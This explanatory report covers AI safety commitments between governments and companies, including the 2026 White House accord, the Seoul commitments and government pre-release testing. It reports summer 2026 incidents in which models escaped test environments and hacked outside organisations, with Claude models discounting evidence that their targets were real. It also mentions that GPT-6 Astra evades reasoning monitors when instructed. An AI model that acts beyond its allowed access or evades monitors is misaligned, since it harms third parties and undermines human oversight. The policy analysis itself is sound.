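# Safety and security commitments between governments and AI companies

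## What are AI safety and security commitments, and why do governments ask for them?

AI safety and security commitments are promises that the companies building the most capable AI systems make to governments. A company may promise to let officials test a new system, to protect it from theft, to report accidents or to admit outside inspectors. Most of these commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law requires companies to make them. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced a set of voluntary commitments from seven American companies. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed another, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

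### One promise, from request to performance

Pre-deployment testing is among the most concrete of these promises. People from outside the company examine a model before the public can use it.

In the United States, a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, asks for these commitments. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

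The company then hands over a model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model with its safeguards on will refuse a dangerous request, so the tester can't learn whether it could have carried the request out. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The government learns what the model can do, and the company can choose to use the findings to improve its product.

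Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute. It has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2024 it published the results of a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model, which it ran jointly with the American office.

On 2 June 2026 Trump widened the American invitation to developers by executive order. He told agencies to set up a scheme that lets a developer give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. Developers are free to decline (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*).

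Neither CAISI nor AISI can block a model's release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, guidelines and evaluations among CAISI's tasks, but no licensing power. The June order also has a clause, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, against reading it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". AISI is a research body, not a regulator. If evaluators find something alarming on day 29, the testing arrangement doesn't prevent the company from releasing the model on day 31.

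### What the promises cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The 2023 promises used a narrower definition, which Ee and O'Brien quote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under that wording, the promises don't apply to a new model that falls slightly short of the current leader.

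Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the product without paying for the research or computing behind it.

Security commitments are promises to protect models, weights and company systems from theft, sabotage or intrusion. Safety commitments are promises about preventing harm from a model's behaviour or use. One event can involve both. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. These were security breaches for those organisations and safety failures for Anthropic, because its own models broke in. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects disclosures of this kind with the accord's wording on unintended hacking.

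Companies usually publish a safety framework for such risks, which describes the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

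Astra reached that level, which triggered extra protections rather than a halt, and OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger barriers against harmful cyber activity, stricter isolation of the systems on which the company develops such models, encryption of saved copies, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. The company also disclosed that Astra sometimes evades the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to. These measures go well beyond a general promise to be careful, but OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided that the protections were sufficient.

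### From public pledge to statute

Commitments differ most in what happens after a breach. A formal commitment is one that somebody can enforce through a contract, a statute or a regulator. The first two forms in the table below are not formal in this sense.

| Form | Example | Who can complain about a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The 2026 accord | Anyone, though usually not in court | Bad publicity, lost trust, calls for a law |
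| Signed agreement | CAISI's testing agreements | The agency that signed it | Renegotiation, or an end to cooperation |
| Contract | A government purchase with security conditions | The other party | Termination, damages, lost business |
| Statute | The European Union's AI Act | A regulator or prosecutor, sometimes an injured person | Fines or binding orders |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. On 3 December 2026 the six signatories accepted their first deadlines. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor (an outside body that checks whether the company's controls work) and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according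 to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it no work until the summer.

A pledge can have legal consequences, because consumer-protection authorities can act against a company whose public statements deceive its customers. But they have to prove deception, and when a company has pledged only to "aim" at something, it is hard to show that it did not try.

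A signed agreement at least names another party who will notice if the company doesn't provide the model. NIST's announcement of the May agreements lists no penalty for failing to do so. A contract goes further because each side exchanges something of value, and a court can award damages if one side doesn't perform. Statutes apply to companies whether or not they have agreed to anything.

The difference between a government request and an order became visible on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had received what it called an "export controls directive" based on "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department's letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic cut off every customer to be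 sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CAISI, which is part of the same department, could only have requested the restrictions.

### Why governments ask and companies agree

Governments ask for promises partly because promises can be made quickly. The accord followed a summer of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, and it needed no vote, draft regulation or public comment period.

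Governments also lack people who understand the technology well enough to write detailed rules for it. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it, the successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. Such an office gains a lot when a company volunteers its models and engineers. But its lack of expertise also makes it less able to judge whether the company has kept its commitments, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

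Governments also seek voluntary commitments for political reasons. A law needs a majority and a president willing to sign it, but a promise can go ahead while legislators disagree. In 2026 much of the resistance to binding rules came from inside the administration. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on an order about pre-release vetting, and an early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials had also considered a 90-day review period. The order Trump signed in June made vetting voluntary and allowed for 30 days of review.

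That draft gave companies a reason to cooperate, because helping a voluntary scheme work weakens the case for a compulsory one. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the June scheme might also prove close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Companies also care about their reputations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's testing agreements as a way to build public trust, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House of the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies can be expected to describe their own motives this way, but these accounts are plausible because businesses and public agencies hesitate to buy a product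 that frightens them.

The least obvious motive is the wish for common rules. A company that spends a month on testing loses customers to rivals that spend none, but nobody falls behind if they all spend the month. Companies may fear that antitrust law forbids them to agree on such rules among themselves, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement in 2023 might ease that fear. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to develop shared practices. The signatories of the 2026 accord also agreed to meet regularly and set standards.

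They wanted different things from the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slower development, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's statement as a claim that the job was done.

### The commitment problem

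A commitment can become harder to keep after a company makes it. Suppose a company agrees in June to give the government 30 days with its next model. It has no model ready, so the promise delays nothing, and the company gets good publicity immediately. By November the model is finished, and a competitor is about to release a stronger one. Each day of waiting now loses the company customers, and the publicity from June no longer helps. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Even if the company meant what it said, everyone can foresee that it will later have a reason to break its promise.

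A little arithmetic shows what the outcome depends on. Let *g* be what the company gains from each day of earlier release and *d* the number of days it would save. Let *p* be the chance that anyone detects the breach and *L* the loss that follows detection. A company that looks only at its profits keeps the promise when

*p* × *L* > *g* × *d*.

In June *g* is zero, so any penalty is enough to deter a company from breaking its promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that by November *g* is $5 million and *d* is 30. Breaking the promise then brings in $150 million, and with an even chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $300 million to deter it. A statute raises the loss, *L*, and an inspector raises the chance of detection, *p*. Common rules lower *g*, because a company gains less by rushing, and loses less by waiting, when its rivals have to wait too. Some executives will keep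 a costly promise out of conviction, but outsiders cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

AI companies were under clear financial pressure on the day of the accord. Basu recounts that while the executives sat with Trump, OpenAI was presenting products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started to break into other organisations' systems. Reuters had just reported that Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These events show how much financial pressure a promise to slow down would have to withstand, though they don't prove that anyone broke a promise.

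Companies can also avoid breaking their commitments by promising less. Ee and O'Brien noted that the 2023 commitments did not explain how the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would affect whether a company released the model. A company could therefore test a model, find a danger and release the model anyway without breaking the commitments.

Governments also have trouble making lasting commitments. The office that signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 has since changed its name twice, renegotiated the terms, and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report to it informally. A company that gives the government access to its models has to consider how a later administration might use that access.

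### Three audiences

A promise about AI safety reaches the public, the government and rival states, and what persuades one of them may leave another unmoved.

Members of the public cannot inspect a model, so they need plain-language results from somebody with no stake in the product. Because CAISI is not publishing reports, people have to rely more on what the companies publish about themselves.

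The government needs details that would be dangerous to publish. To judge whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid, government evaluators want the model without its safeguards, a secure room to test it in, and a full record of what it did. They can accept this evidence even if nobody else ever sees it.

A rival state distrusts both the government and the companies that make a commitment. When the US government announces that American companies have promised restraint, Chinese officials see one competitor vouching for another. The announcement of the 2026 accord did little to ease that suspicion. Trump made it while rejecting calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). CAISI's published tasks include assessing the systems of "adversaries" and working to ensure American dominance of international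 standards, and in July 2026 it examined the hacking abilities of a Chinese model, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records. A clean report from CAISI may reassure an American senator, but the US government will not show Chinese officials the classified tests that satisfy it. They would want evidence they could check themselves, or conduct that would require too great a sacrifice for an insincere government to imitate.

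## What have AI companies promised governments since 2023?

AI companies have made three main sets of promises to governments: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026. The 2023 commitments are a list of good practices. In Seoul the companies also promised not to release, or even develop, a model whose dangers they could not control. The 2026 accord mostly covers how each company supervises itself.

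| | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven in July 2023, eight more that September, Apple in July 2024 | Sixteen at the announcement in May 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
| Models | Those more powerful than anything already on the market | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models | "Frontier models" |
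| Main duties | Testing, information sharing, security, public reporting, research | Define intolerable risks; hold back models that exceed them | Internal controls, a checking team, an external auditor, a board committee |
| Typical verbs | "work toward", "invest in", "prioritize" | "will", "should", "commit not to" | "implement", "empower", "partner with" |
| Deadline | None | A published safety framework by February 2025 | None at signing; first dates set on 3 December 2026 |
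| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The company, with outside help "as appropriate" | The company's own team, an auditor it hires, its board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

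The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. They said they would also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

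Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Ten months later, the Seoul signatories repeated the list almost word for word in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies commit "to work toward information sharing" and "to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", but the text sets no amount or date for either. Hiring one more security engineer would count as investing, and sending somebody to a meeting would arguably count as working toward sharing. The promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations is easier to check because anybody can see whether the report exists.

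The promises about particular models covered only those more advanced than the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A software company like Adobe or Palantir could therefore sign without owning any model that the testing promise covered.

The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, so by their own terms the commitments still apply, though the administration that collected them left office in January 2025.

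### The Seoul promise to hold a model back

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and Naver, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. All sixteen promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

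Under the framework described in the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless protections reduced them. It describes the protections that will keep each risk below its threshold and what it will do if they fall short. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no protection can achieve this, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

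Suppose a company decides that its model must never be able to guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that a new model can. The company adds a filter that blocks such requests, checks the identity of customers who work in biology, and tests again. If its testers can no longer get usable instructions out of the model, the company may release it. If they still can, and the company has no better protection to try, it has promised not to release the model and to stop developing it.

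A dangerous ability therefore doesn't trigger a halt by itself, because the decision depends on the risk that remains after protections. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra with extra protections rather than halting.

How strict the promise is depends on the company's own judgement. A company may proceed if it "assess[es] that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and it also chooses the thresholds. Under commercial pressure, it could set a high threshold or underestimate a risk. It could also rewrite its framework, since the companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. This condition has some value because journalists and competitors can see if a company raises a threshold just before a launch.

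The commitments mostly use "will" for things a company can do alone, such as assessing risks, setting thresholds, describing its protections and assigning staff. They often use "should" for steps that involve other people. Companies "should" consider the results of outside evaluations, define thresholds with input from trusted actors such as their home governments, and share with those actors the details that are too sensitive to publish. A company could therefore write its framework without consulting anyone and ignore some recommendations without breaking a promise. It would have to say so, though, because the companies "will" explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

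The Seoul definition of a frontier model is slightly wider than the 2023 one because it includes models that only match the most advanced existing models. But both definitions compare a model with the best ones available at the time. A model released in 2026 with the abilities of the best models of 2024 therefore falls outside them, even if some of those abilities are dangerous.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

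In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In one case, OpenAI's technology hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball credits this incident with setting off the latest push for safety measures. Months earlier, according to company emails seen by The New York Times, OpenAI executives had called for faster testing. The tests then went ahead without adequate security checks.

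Anthropic's four cases became public between late July and early September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real and continued. Mascellino reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which a model got beyond its test environment. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

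These cases exposed a gap in the earlier pledges, which relied heavily on testing to catch dangers before release, because the testing itself caused the harm. A company could keep its promise to test a model thoroughly and still let it run unchecked on someone else's servers during the tests.

By late September the pressure had started to affect product plans. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had made this decision itself, and the accord that followed left such decisions to the companies.

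### Who drafted the accord, and who did not sign

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation the previous week at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped win over the other guests, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

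A company that would be bound by the promise therefore wrote its first draft. This helps because companies know which controls they can run, but it also makes the text less likely to include anything they would strongly object to doing. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump also signed, "as president" in his words, but all the duties in the accord's four layers fall on the companies.

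Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch. Both companies had accepted the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), dated December, argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". It also calls for a discussion about putting the most dangerous capabilities off limits. The accord contains neither idea, so Microsoft's absence should not be read as hostility to oversight, and the list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies would accept strict rules.

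### The accord, layer by layer

The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. The signed document uses a different name, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces nearly all of the text in a story from the news agency ANI.

The document begins with the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". ANI paraphrased what follows as saying that companies "must" have processes for resolving problems promptly, while Mascellino wrote that they "should" establish four layers of controls and audits. The six signatories are clearer about their own commitment in the closing lines, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law ever requires these steps.

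Internal controls are the layer closest to the technology. Each company is to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The monitoring covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and applies during training as well as after release. Monitoring during training matters because a model can do damage before any customer has used it, as the summer's break-ins showed.

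The same layer contains the accord's most demanding words, which require each company to "ensure" that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this commits companies to a result, so a single unauthorised break-in by a model would breach the accord even if the company had monitored it diligently. The word "unintended" leaves room for legitimate security work, such as asking a model to attack the company's own network to find its weak points.

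Each company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that its controls work and that problems get fixed. Banks manage risk in a similar way, with some employees running the controls and others checking them. How much this achieves depends on the team's power, and the accord would allow either a team that can delay a launch or one that can only write a memo about it.

For the next layer, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator typically tests a model, for example by trying to get it to write a computer virus, while an auditor examines the company's procedures, perhaps by checking whether staff investigated every alarm in the past month. Under the accord, this outsider is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", which is closer to auditing even if the company calls the outsider an evaluator.

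This check is much weaker because the auditor tests a company's safeguards against the company's own intentions. If a company designs a monitor to examine one in every hundred of its AI agents' work sessions, and the monitor does so, the company passes even if that is too few to catch a break-in. An accountant auditing a firm's books can compare them with accounting standards that the firm did not write. The accord contains no such standards for AI safety, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop them.

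The last layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must make sure that the company fixes the problems they find. This lets a worried employee or auditor raise concerns without going through the chief executive. However, "independent" could mean many things under the accord. For example, directors who have no job at the company may owe their seats to a controlling shareholder who wants to release the model soon.

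All of this oversight stays inside the company or with people it has hired, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see an audit. Nor does any of them require a company to hold back a dangerous model. A board committee might insist on it as the only way to fix a problem, but it might also accept a repair after release. Five of the six signatories had made the stricter promise in Seoul, and nothing in the four layers cancels it. (Nvidia was not among the original sixteen.)

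The text ends by looking ahead to legislation, though without much urgency: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### "Like a constitution" or "a start"?

Trump enthusiastically called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Johnson called it "a statement of principles" and stressed that the commitments were voluntary. Johnson's description fits the text better, because Americans can go to court when an official violates the Constitution, and the accord offers no comparable remedy.

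Trump expected companies to behave because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and he predicted that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies do face some legal risk when a model misbehaves. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit in which the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the model acted autonomously. But the lawsuit relies on a California statute about computer access, so a similar case would pose little threat to a company that merely failed to set up its board committee.

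The president also doubted that outsiders could do the job. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency best placed to act when a company's public promises are deceptive.

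The signatories seemed to expect more to follow. Zuckerberg, the accord's main author, and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that how to address the technology's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". These remarks are hard to reconcile with Sacks's satisfaction with the accord.

Outside experts were similarly divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California (USC), thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including by inventing better safety measures. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at USC, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the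 summer's hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went furthest, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between companies would reduce the risks. The point about the race is hard to answer. If an auditor finds a serious fault in a company's monitoring that takes six weeks to repair, the accord calls for the company to repair it but doesn't stop a competitor from taking its customers in the meantime.

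### The first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". By December the administration had an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the first dates that evening, as Stan reports.

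| Layer | Due by 31 December 2026 | Due by 31 January 2027 | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | Putting all the technical controls into operation |
| Internal team | Form the team | – | Completing its first check |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | – | Finishing an audit |
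| Board committee | – | Aim to meet and review compliance | Fixing the problems it finds |

Some of these commitments are worded more firmly than others. The companies "committed to having in place" their minimum standards, according to the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, but they promised only that each "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

The statement also describes the work of the team and the auditor differently from the accord. Under the statement, companies are to form the team and hire the auditor "to monitor model safety". In the accord, internal controls monitor the models, and the team and the auditor check whether those controls work. The difference may just be loose drafting by a press office. But if companies took the statement literally, they could hire a firm to run extra tests on their models without asking it to examine their own procedures,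 leaving no outside check on their monitoring.

The order of the deadlines also creates practical problems. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have no written standard to apply. If the board committees meet by the end of January, the auditors will have had a few weeks at most, and the committees may have to rely on what management tells them when they review compliance.

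The White House set no date for the shared standards that the six companies agreed to develop. Until those standards exist, each company writes its own minimum standards and timetable. One company could promise to install a control in February and another could promise the same control for the following autumn, and both would have met the December deadline.

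## How does government testing of AI models before release work without a law?

Without a law, governments test AI models before release at the companies' invitation. The first American memoranda of understanding were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Such agreements still give officials direct access to the model, unlike the 2026 accord.

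### A test from start to finish

The first memoranda between developers and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) provided for "access to major new models" both before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's announcements don't include a minimum number of days, a list of tests or a required form of access, so CAISI and the developer presumably settle these for each model.

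The developer can give the testers an account on its own servers or deliver a copy of the weights to run on government machines. An account is quicker to set up and keeps the weights with the company, but the company's staff could in principle see the testers' questions, which is a problem when those questions draw on weapons secrets. Testing in a classified setting avoids this problem but leaves the government holding sensitive material. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that attackers might target federal systems holding details of many companies' models.

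The developer also has to choose when to hand the model over. In August 2026, officials encouraged companies to share models that were close to release instead of early versions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Testing at that stage lets testers examine nearly the same product customers will get, but it leaves the company little time to fix a serious flaw.

Testers often work on a model with reduced safeguards. To measure hacking ability, they might build a copy of an office network, give the model ordinary attack tools and count how often it gets in. For biology, they might measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. One group of volunteers plans a laboratory procedure with the model's help, another uses only a search engine, and specialists mark both sets of plans. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and NIST is taking public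 comments on CAISI's draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

CAISI is too small to have enough expertise on every danger, so it draws on the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

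Afterwards, the testers tell the company what they found, for example that its filter blocks a direct request for attack code but misses the same request split into ten innocent-looking pieces. The company can retrain the model, tighten the filter, delay the launch or do nothing. According to NIST, the agreements also cover assessment after release, so testers can check whether the company fixed the flaw.

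### From two agreements to five

NIST announced the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, under President Joe Biden. It said they were for research on how to evaluate and reduce safety risks, and that the centre would also work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback.

The Trump administration had renegotiated the two older agreements by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a spokesperson called them "ongoing" and said that they "reflect updated MOUs". NIST said only that the changes followed directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. But NIST's emphasis had clearly moved to national security and "the state of international AI competition", and it did not mention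 Britain.

That same month, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and did not explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Meta, which signed the accord in September, was not among the five companies with agreements in May. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

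### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 put the security agencies in charge of a second route to testing. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

Under the order, officials first develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if it does, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Banks, hospitals or power companies could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before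 attackers get access to the model.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. If a company plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, officials could start work at the end of January.

The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. CAISI has a minor role in the order itself. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST.

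### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a procedure that companies could use. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

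Officials presented the document at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so companies were "essentially relying on memory", as another Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) put it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefings faced a difficult choice about whether to opt in, because they had not seen the terms.

Some companies had more influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives different groups different versions of a product and compares the results. The scope of this exemption matters a good deal because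 an A/B test with a million customers looks much like a release.

People who attended the briefings gave Axios an outline:

| Question | What they described | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk |
| Who reviews them? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which officials, and how a company should approach them |
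| How does the government protect them? | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs | Who has access |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | Which partners, and whether foreign governments can be among them |
| What happens after an accident? | No process for reporting it publicly | Whether one would follow |

One source told Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping the exact threshold secret, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the document, which is also secret and includes the steps a company should follow.

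The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Testing before release would be most valuable for these models, because a company cannot recall weights that others have copied. A closed model can still be switched off if someone discovers a danger after launch, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

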